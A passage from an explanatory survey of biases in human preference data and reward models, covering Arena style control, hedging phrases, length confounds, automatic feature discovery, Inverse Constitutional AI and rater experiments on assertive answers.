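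The French government backs a similar voting site, Compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes there, all in French, across 116 models. After allowing for other measured traits, the two most stable correlates of winning were bold text and a varied vocabulary. Long texts repeat more words than short ones, so the study used a vocabulary measure that depends comparatively little on length.

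### How style control works

Arena voters compare different models' answers, which differ in quality as well as style. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, describes a method called style control for separating the two. Style control starts with the ordinary leaderboard's Bradley–Terry formula, which has a rating β for each model, and adds each measured difference in style as a covariate (an additional variable).

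P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each weight γ is the same for every model. For length, the comparison is

z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

and LMSYS then normalises it so that the weights of different traits are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02 before normalisation, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although 20 tokens separate each pair.

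The fit estimates all the β and γ values together, but the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by β alone. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a ratings gap of 0.41, and A's answers are always longer by one normalised unit. LMSYS estimated the weight on length at 0.249. Subtracting this leaves a gap of 0.16, so A would be expected to win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

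The weight on length, γ, comes mainly from variation between prompts. If A does better than usual when its answer is unusually long compared with B's, the fit raises γ. A constant length difference between the two models can't determine γ, because a higher rating for A would explain the votes equally well. Style control still applies γ to that constant difference, which assumes that voters react to it in the same way as they react to variation between prompts.

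LMSYS fitted the model with both kinds of trait and with each kind alone:

| Trait | Weight, all four traits | Weight, formatting only | Weight, length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally rated models. An answer one standard deviation ahead in lists would win 51%. Adding length to the formula cuts the weight on lists by almost three-quarters, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them, or for something else about those answers.

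The corrections were large enough to reorder the leaderboard. Models whose ratings are too close to separate can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Scale AI uses nearly the same formula, but with the absolute difference in token counts rather than the proportional one. In September 2025, controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because the API version of o3 often returned unformatted text.

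The voting site, now called Arena, has kept style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a July 2025 data release, compares style-controlled scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the operators switched the ranking of search-enabled models to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings while they studied how style affects votes on search. That implies style control was the default for at least some other rankings by then. Style control still seemed to underlie the main text ranking in mid-2026, when the Hugging Face user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model in the site's top ten was missing from its published data. A maintainer then added the model.

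Arena has extended the same technique to other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from chats that started with one model and that it turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the left-hand answer and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so Arena added a covariate for each bias.

Arena's *sentiment control*, a post from April 2025, adds controls for emoji count and emotional tone, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Controlling for these traits lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes. Arena suggests that some users had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". A covariate for tone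 would count the harshness as style even though those users wanted it.

### Expressions of uncertainty

A confident tone is harder to count than bullet points. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched for fixed phrases that express doubt ("weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe") or certainty ("strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain"). They collected 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from the output of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, and refined the search until hand checks showed it was over 90% accurate. They ran it on four datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a reward model: two from OpenAI (WebGPT and a set of summaries), Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise.

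Weakeners, which express doubt, appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. The team had expected raters to favour strengtheners, which express certainty, but these were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, so these rates imply that raters chose 47% of the answers containing a weakener and 48% of those containing a strengthener, slightly disfavouring both to about the same degree.

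Direct comparisons between the two kinds of answer give more support to the team's conclusion that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. Raters preferred answers with weakeners 8% less often than answers with strengtheners, and 9% less often than plain ones. They also preferred plain answers to strengthened ones by 9%. These results are hard to reconcile, because if plain answers beat both other kinds by the same margin, a Bradley–Terry model would predict a tie between weakeners and strengtheners. The groups of pairs probably differed in other ways too.

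A preference for plain answers over hedged ones may still be a preference for confidence, because people tend to take an answer that mentions no doubt as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI's replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

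The OpenAssistant reward model showed a much stronger preference than the labels did. The team gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with replies built from common phrases like "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain replies and weakeners implies that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The scores suggest that the reward model learned to penalise hedging. However, such short replies are unlike most of its training data, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how it would score full answers.

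The labels also have weaknesses. Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise is a synthetic dataset, so the pooled rates don't describe human raters alone. The other three datasets date from 2022 or earlier, when models wrote worse answers than current models do and may have hedged in different places.

Hedged answers may also lose because they are more often wrong. In the team's separate test on multiple-choice questions, answers with weakeners were correct 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. Raters who could recognise correct answers and cared only about correctness would then choose fewer hedged answers, even if they didn't dislike hedges. The test used different models and prompts from the preference datasets, so the size of this effect in the labels is unknown.

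The result for strengtheners does not necessarily contradict the regression by Sharma and colleagues, in which an assertive tone was among the better predictors of a rater's choice. GPT-4 judged the tone of whole answers for that regression, and a flat statement of fact can be assertive without any phrase about certainty. The regression also controlled for truthfulness, so accuracy is a less likely explanation for the effect of tone, provided GPT-4 could tell the two traits apart. Experiments that vary an answer's assertiveness directly give better evidence on whether accuracy explains the effect.

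### When the longer answer is better

Length can predict the label even if raters have no taste for it. Imagine 100 comparisons of cooking instructions. In 30 of them, one answer leaves out a necessary step, and the rater always chooses the complete one. The extra step usually takes extra words, so the complete answer is the longer one in 24 of these pairs and the shorter one in the other 6. In the remaining 70 pairs both answers are complete, and the rater in effect tosses a coin, so the longer answer wins 35. Altogether the longer answer wins

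24 + 35 = 59 times out of 100

This is close to the figure for Stack Exchange and higher than the one for WebGPT, even though nobody chose an answer for its length. An auditor who had only word counts would report a length bias. Knowing which answers were complete would let the auditor look at only the 70 equal pairs, which show no preference for length.

Controlling for length doesn't solve this problem and can create the opposite one. Suppose voters care only about the number of useful points in an answer, and each additional point raises an answer's score by 0.4, enough to win 60% of votes against an otherwise equal rival. Every point takes 40 words. Model A makes five points on average and model B makes four, though the number varies from prompt to prompt. Model C makes the same points as B but adds 40 words of padding to every answer.

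| Model | Average useful points | Average words | Ordinary rating | Rating with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 200 | about 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 200 | 0 | −0.4 |

Between A and B, words and points always rise together, so a weight of 0.01 per word fully explains the votes (40 × 0.01 = 0.4) and leaves nothing for A's rating to explain. The controlled leaderboard therefore shows a tie, even though A gives users more. C's padding never won it a vote, but the formula gives all words the same credit, so it has to lower C's rating by 0.4 to match the results. Ranking C below B may be sensible if the leaderboard is meant to discourage padding. If it is meant to identify the model that helps people most, however, showing A and B as tied is a mistake.

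LMSYS acknowledges the difficulty with the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that sets out its steps is likely to be both longer and better. It therefore calls its analysis observational. A style-controlled rating estimates how well a model would do if its answers matched its rivals' on the measured traits, which is different from how good the model is.

These weights may not measure how much users value each trait. Scale AI included loading time as a covariate and found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a delay with more thorough thinking, but adds that traits missing from the formula could explain the result. If slower answers are better in some way that the covariates don't capture, the weight on loading time will partly reflect that difference. The same might be true of the weight on length.

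Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the correlation between length and preference from the data before training. They discarded comparisons until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. A reward model trained on the balanced WebGPT data had an accuracy of 52.6%, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing. The original model may have learned little apart from length, or balancing may have removed many of the comparisons in which the longer answer won because it was better. Balancing also left less data to learn from. On Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9% while the correlation between score and length nearly disappeared, so those labels clearly carried some information that didn't depend on length.

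The reason for the correlation matters when judging raters, but may matter less for what a reward model learns. In the cooking example, a model that could count words but couldn't detect a missing step would learn a length bonus of about 0.36 points, the score gap that corresponds to 59%. It would also give that bonus to padding, much as a bonus learned from warranted agreement can spread to flattery.

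### Changing one trait at a time

Researchers can separate the effect of a trait from that of quality by writing the answers themselves. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers that contained a particular kind of formatting, such as bold text, lists or emojis, and produced a second version of each without it. They made 200 pairs for each of six kinds of formatting. A judge with no preference about the formatting would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with lists 75.75%.

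Both versions had the same content, so better content can't explain these preferences, though it might explain the Arena votes. However, the judges were all language models, and they disagreed with one another. A reward model called FsfairX chose bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%. The emoji results are especially weak evidence of what people prefer, since Arena voters did not favour emojis in the team's own count.

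The opposite approach is to make one answer worse on purpose. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji generated answers with deliberate flaws and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This would be hard to show by auditing ordinary labels, because the auditors would first have to establish which answers were wrong.

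Some traits are hard to change without also changing the content. A writer can remove bold type without changing a word, but can't double an answer's length without adding either information or padding. A rater who prefers the original to a padded version has shown a dislike of padding, but not necessarily of long answers in general. Formatting can't always be separated from content either. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph while cooking, and deleting a link removes a source the reader could check.

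Auditors who randomly assigned the style of live answers would not have to guess which other traits to control for. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials on length and formatting, but the analysis of tone that Arena published in 2025 was still observational.

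## Finding rewarded traits without naming them in advance

Every audit described so far began with someone suspecting that raters might favour a particular trait, such as long answers, agreeable ones or bold type. The auditors then measured the trait and compared it with the labels. This method can only test traits that someone has already thought of. In HH-RLHF, for example, answers that end with a stock question such as "Anything else?" win more often than other answers of the same length, and few auditors would have thought to look for that.

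Testing reward models for a list of known biases still reveals a good deal. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured known biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found two less familiar biases, one towards the style of particular models and one related to answer order. But He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, argue that attributes chosen in advance are often too coarse to describe what a reward model responds to, and can't reveal a preference outside the list.

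Movva and colleagues' method finds how paired answers tend to differ before naming those differences, then checks which ones predict the rater's choice. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment, the Reddit votes in Stanford Human Preferences, and two other datasets.

### From a pair of answers to a named trait

Suppose a user asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One answer uses emojis and says it depends on what you believe. The other says yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich. An embedding model, a network that gives similar texts similar numbers, converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one list from the other gives a numerical record of how the answers differ, but a person couldn't interpret any single number in it.

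The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to compress its input into a short code, in which most entries must be zero, and then rebuild the input from that code. Because it can use only a few entries at a time, each entry tends to stand for a pattern that recurs across many inputs. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset. Each has 32 entries, called features, and about four are active for an average pair. A feature is positive if answer A has more of the pattern, negative if answer B does, and zero if the answers don't differ in it. For the hot dog question, one active feature might correspond to emojis and another to making the answer depend on personal belief.

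Autoencoders that researchers use to study the internals of language models often have tens of thousands of features. Here the team found that adding features mostly produced repetition and did not improve predictions of choices, though it did produce some new traits. On Community Alignment, going from 32 features to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72. An audit with 32 features therefore finds common differences but may miss rare ones.

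To name each feature, GPT-5 then reads five pairs of answers in which the feature is especially strong and describes how the answers differ. It does this five times, with different pairs each time. To check the descriptions, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits each description better. The team keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drops the feature if that correlation could be due to chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

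This test is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average correlation was 0.33, so a description can fit its feature quite loosely. The Arena feature described as refusing the user's request is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model the team used to look for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the actual pairs.

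Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α allows for a general lean towards one position. The team reports the result as a win-rate change, the difference in the predicted chance of winning between having more of the trait and having less, at equal length. If the order of the answers doesn't matter, a change of −31 points means that the answer with the trait wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%. (A formula in the appendix seems to measure the change from an even contest instead. On that reading the largest effect, −48 points, would leave an answer with a 2% chance of winning, which is hard to believe.)

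Length is the only other trait in the regression, so two traits that tend to occur together can both get credit for the same choices, unlike in the analysis by Sharma and colleagues.

### What the offered answers allow an audit to measure

The first two steps don't need labels, so a developer can run them before paying any raters. They identify the dataset's measurable preferences, which are the traits on which its answers differ. The last step identifies which of these preferences are expressed.

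PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the features found in preference data depend on the answers being compared. Both projects asked people to start conversations about their values, yet the features are very different. In PRISM, many concern whether the model engages at all. On abortion or religion, for example, one answer gives substantive information and the other declines, or only one mentions being an AI. In Community Alignment, the features are mostly about content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations, practical steps versus advice about mindset, or optimism versus criticism of society.

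The likely reason is that the projects obtained their answers differently. PRISM's 21 models differed in tone and in readiness to refuse, whereas the single model behind Community Alignment varied the content of its answers but kept a fairly constant style. A developer would therefore learn little from Community Alignment about how people feel about refusals, however many raters it employed, and little from PRISM about whether people want luxury hotels or cheap ones.

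### What the raters rewarded

In nearly every dataset, raters prefer direct, on-topic answers and prefer structured formatting to paragraphs. Most other preferences appear in only one or a few datasets. The table lists some of the larger and more relevant effects, with the share of pairs in which the answers differed on each trait.

| Dataset | Trait | Win-rate change (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
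| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refusing the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Going along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
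| PRISM | Asserting definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 | 12% |

Effect sizes are not comparable across datasets. For PRISM, the team compared only the best and worst answers in each set. For Reddit, it kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. Clear-cut comparisons like these tend to produce larger effects than Arena's, which include every vote for one answer or the other.

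A search for length or flattery would have missed the penalty for refusals on Arena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one answer typically turned down a toxic request while the other fulfilled it, often with unsafe content. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. They also voted against answers that avoided sexual content (−14 points), and this effect did not change when the team removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Reversing the labels on the worst examples made a reward model trained on Arena data much safer.

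The bonus for Markdown on Arena looks too large compared with the style control results. LMSYS's weights for lists, headings and bold text add up to 0.074, so an answer one standard deviation ahead in all three would win about 52% of votes between equally rated models. The 19-point bonus corresponds to 59.5%. The two analyses use different votes and units, which could explain some of the gap. But style control also gives each model its own rating, while the regression on features doesn't account for which model wrote the answer. If stronger models use more Markdown, some of the 19-point bonus is due to their other strengths.

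Preferences about confidence vary more between datasets than studies of hedging phrases might suggest. Reddit voters reward definitive answers, and HH-RLHF crowdworkers penalise uncertainty. PRISM participants penalise both definite opinions and refusals to give an opinion, and they favour a neutral tone on religion and politics. They apparently wanted the model to discuss controversial subjects without taking a side. A reward model could therefore learn to avoid sounding uncertain if trained on HH-RLHF, but to avoid sounding too sure if trained on PRISM.

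The feature in HH-RLHF also combines honest admissions of ignorance with unhelpful evasion, which an auditor would want to separate. Its description covers both an assistant that admits it doesn't know a drug's side effects and one that changes the subject, so the −14 points can't show how much of the penalty falls on honesty. Movva and colleagues make the related point that raters may have meant to reward useful answers, but a model could learn from the same labels never to express doubt.

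The features that the team lists for the five datasets in the table don't include agreement with the user's views, and the closest ones have almost no effect. In HH-RLHF, expressing affirmation or good wishes makes no difference, and on Reddit, answering directly without deferring or challenging the user's premise adds 1 point. This is weak evidence against a preference for sycophancy, because the embeddings cover the answers without the prompt. Whether "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic or accurate depends on the user's message, which the method doesn't take into account. Sharma and colleagues told GPT-4 what to look for and gave it the whole exchange, and they did find a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF.

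### The same trait in different datasets

Each autoencoder learns its own features, so the team needed another way to compare datasets. They chose 12 traits general enough to occur in several datasets, then had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of each trait, using 10,000 pairs per dataset. They estimated the win-rate changes as before, controlling for length.

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's users strongly prefer an informal tone, while in PRISM informality hurts an answer more than any other trait. A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences helps an answer on Reddit and hurts it in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues call this last trait anti-sycophantic, but it would include both a useful warning about a bad investment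 and a needlessly gloomy reply about holiday plans.

HH-RLHF and Arena also conflict over dangerous requests. Labels in HH-RLHF favour declining to help with violence or crime, while votes in Arena count against refusals more than anything else. This probably reflects the tasks more than the raters. Workers in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF picked the more harmful answer, so their labels show that they could recognise harm, not that they would have wanted their own requests refused. Arena's visitors voted on responses to requests they had typed themselves because they wanted an answer.

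Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. If raters favour a trait in one part of the mixture and disfavour it in another, the reward model may learn an average that matches neither part, unless it can distinguish the two kinds of conversation by their prompts.

### Why sustainability lost

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points. The examples suggest that raters dislike this emphasis when the user hasn't asked about the environment. When one user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, the preferred answer suggests a classic black tuxedo, while the other says that sustainability should come first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. Another user wants help building a first website and is told to look for a host that runs on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because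 about 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

The way the project generated its answers may have produced this pattern. A model that has to answer a question about clothes in four ways, each expressing different values, will probably put environmental values into one of them, whether or not they fit. Answers also gained 20 points when they did not stress community ties and 19 when they did not stress technology, as one would expect if raters were mainly rejecting digressions. But the sustainability penalty varied with raters' politics, so irrelevance is probably not the whole explanation.

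A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise digressions, as the raters intended, or to penalise any mention of sustainability. In the second case, it may mark down a good answer to someone who asks how to cut their household's emissions. Collecting comparisons in which sustainability is relevant to the prompt would help to separate the two traits.

Movva and colleagues warn that they can't be sure any of their features influenced the raters, because a feature may only correlate with whatever did. They add that a model can learn a feature even if it isn't causal, so a misleading correlation in the labels can still shape an assistant.

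### How much of the choice the features explain

To find out how much their features miss, the team compared them with a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, which had the full text. They used AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model rates A's chances higher in a pair where the rater chose A than in a pair where the rater chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column below is the features' improvement over guessing divided by the reward model's.

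| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

On Arena, a few named traits predict votes almost as well as the reward model does, so the features account for nearly everything that could be learned from those labels. On HH-RLHF, the features miss most of the predictable signal. Much of it is lost before the autoencoder is involved, since a regression on the embeddings themselves reaches an AUC of only 0.647. Adding information about how the answers relate to the prompt raises that to 0.674. Sharma's two dozen traits predicted 71.3% of choices in the helpfulness part of the same dataset. Accuracy and AUC are different measures, but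 for HH-RLHF, a list written in advance seems to have captured more than the automatic search did.

These figures describe conversations without an objectively correct answer. The team filtered out questions that have one, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate the choice between responses and embeddings are unlikely to register it. Doubtful cases were kept. The results therefore don't show whether a well-formatted wrong answer beats a plain right one, and they are limited to English.

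Some Community Alignment raters had written down why they chose an answer, which allowed a further check. A language model found that at least one active feature matched the rater's explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. One rater, for example, liked a bike tour set out as a list because the list made the route easier to follow, and the matching feature was the use of lists. A match required the same subject but not the same direction, so the result shows only that the method finds things raters think about. People's explanations of their own choices are also not always reliable.

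Even better descriptions might leave out part of what raters reward. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 prediction tasks, such as which papers a conference accepts and which jokes get upvotes. For each task, they compared a model limited to written criteria and programmed checks with one that also learned directly from the text. Allowing for criteria their search had missed, they estimate that words and programs can account for at least 85% of the shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, fiction and peer review. These tasks are unlike choosing between a chatbot's answers, and the team does not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, but the result gives some reason to expect that a plain-language audit will also be incomplete.

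### Labels as written principles

An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), looks for the short list of principles that best lets a language model reproduce the raters' choices. This reverses constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a set of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by them.

A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and generates principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For every pair, a model then classifies each remaining principle as favouring the first answer, favouring the second or irrelevant. The algorithm discards principles that predict the labels badly or apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus incorrect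 ones. The top few become the constitution.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on 30 artificial pairs that followed three rules, including preferences for cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The constitutions often came close to the original rules. They then generated constitutions from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with four human labels each, and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o matched the human majority about as well with a constitution as without one. When the team reversed all the labels, GPT-4o alone agreed with 27% of them, and a constitution raised this to 66%.

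The reversed labels are the more informative test because the improvement on them has to come from the constitution. On ordinary labels, a judge that already shares the raters' tastes can reproduce their choices whatever the constitution contains, so high agreement is weak evidence that the principles are the right ones. Even with reversed labels, several different constitutions could fit equally well, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge, and none of them is necessarily what the raters had in mind.

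Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten traits from each method per dataset. Of their own 50 traits, 43 significantly predicted choices when tested together with the method's other traits, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preferences for unsafe answers and Markdown on Arena, and tended to produce general principles such as answering the question directly with specifics. It did at least as well as their method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but many traits from both methods remained significant when all were in the same regression, so an auditor has some reason to use both.

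### Explanations that sound right

A written account of a preference can be convincing but wrong. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, encountered this problem while letting people correct a model's conclusions about their tastes. Before anyone chooses, a language model lists reasons why someone might prefer either of two options and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. The language model also rates options on each dimension, and a preference model then learns how much weight a particular person gives to each.

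The team tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. After 20 choices, a model restricted to the named dimensions predicted a person's other choices better than one restricted to the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Some participants also saw the model's conclusions in words, such as that they love suspense, and could confirm or remove each one. This improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films, though the film participants still clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections.

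Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method offline to a corpus of 50 chatbot answers. The 15 dimensions it found include conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and sustainability. Together they account for about 6% of the variation between the answers' embeddings, compared with 15% for dilemmas and films. No participants chose between these answers, so the study doesn't show whether the dimensions would predict a rater's preferences.

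He and colleagues test explanations of a reward model's scores by editing the answers it scored. A language model reads two answers and proposes traits that might explain the difference in score. Another model adds the trait to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. If edits moved the two scores up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass.

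For the reward model FsfairX, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed, compared with 21% for an existing method that uses predefined attributes. He and colleagues then trained their explainer on the results of such tests, which raised the best pass rate to 48%. More than half of the proposed traits still failed, although each plausibly described how the answers differed. Some may have failed because the edits were clumsy, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about traits that nobody has tested in this way, including the features of Movva and colleagues. A reward model can easily score thousands of edited answers, but finding out whether a trait sways people requires showing the edited answers to raters.

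## Experiments that test what sways raters

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by deliberately changing it, but their judges were language models. Experiments on people can use the same approach. If raters favour the assertive version of an answer over the cautious version, the cause must be the assertiveness or something else that changed with it.

Experiments can also help to explain a rater's choice. Take a user who tells an assistant that sugar makes children hyperactive, which is a misconception. One answer agrees and the other corrects the user. A rater might pick the agreeing answer for any of these reasons:

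- Liking agreement: she believes the claim herself and enjoys seeing it confirmed.
- Missing the error: she tries to work out which answer is right and gets it wrong.
- Relying on a cue: she doesn't check, and takes a confident tone or greater length as a sign of a good answer.

These mechanisms can produce the same label, but they need different remedies. If users favour answers that agree with them, a developer could reduce the effect by having someone else judge the answers. That would do little about missed errors, which raters need more time, more expertise or better evidence to catch. The mechanisms also overlap, since a rater who relies on tone will miss errors in confident answers.

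### Assertive answers and the errors they hide

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers by adding instructions to the prompt, which they hid from raters. One instruction told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic well. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms. Five models, including Llama 2 13B Chat, wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under these instructions or with none.

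Crowdworkers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, marked the errors in each answer. A second group rated each answer's overall quality, and a third rated its assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions might change how many mistakes the models made, the authors also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the authors found a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request. The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the authors'.

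| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

As the answers became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was genuine, they caught only about one in eleven of those in the assertive answers. The crowdworkers also marked fewer answers as misrepresenting the user's request, 2.6% of the assertive version compared with 8.5% of the cautious one, while the authors' rate rose from 14.6% to 19.3%. Complex language had no such effect. The authors found somewhat fewer factual errors in the complex answers, and the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed.

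The authors' figures come from about 60 answers per version, so 24.6% is about 14 answers with errors and 12.5% is about six. By a rough calculation, the crowdworkers' shortfall was 17 percentage points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The authors also acknowledge that their judgements are "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings".

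The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and looking for seven kinds of error. Haste could explain why they missed many errors, but it doesn't by itself explain why they missed more when the answer sounded confident.

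Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made answers shorter, which left fewer statements that could be wrong. Under this instruction, Cohere's Command model answered a question about how to make sloe gin with a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin and an explanation of ordinary gin. A rater who marks that answer down may be objecting to the missing recipe rather than to the cautious tone.

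Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, but Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply come across as more assertive. Instructing models to be more or less assertive gives better evidence of the effect on raters than the correlation does. Asking for assertiveness raised perceived quality only slightly, whereas asking for caution produced the worst-rated answers. Zhou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in existing labels, where hedged answers lost to plain ones but emphatic answers gained nothing.

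### First impressions

In another part of the study, the crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer to the right prompt beside one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The misplaced answer was irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect more factual errors in it. The crowdworkers still marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though their instructions told them to judge each kind of error separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression and then let it influence their specific judgements. A confident tone could similarly create a good impression before the rater has checked anything.

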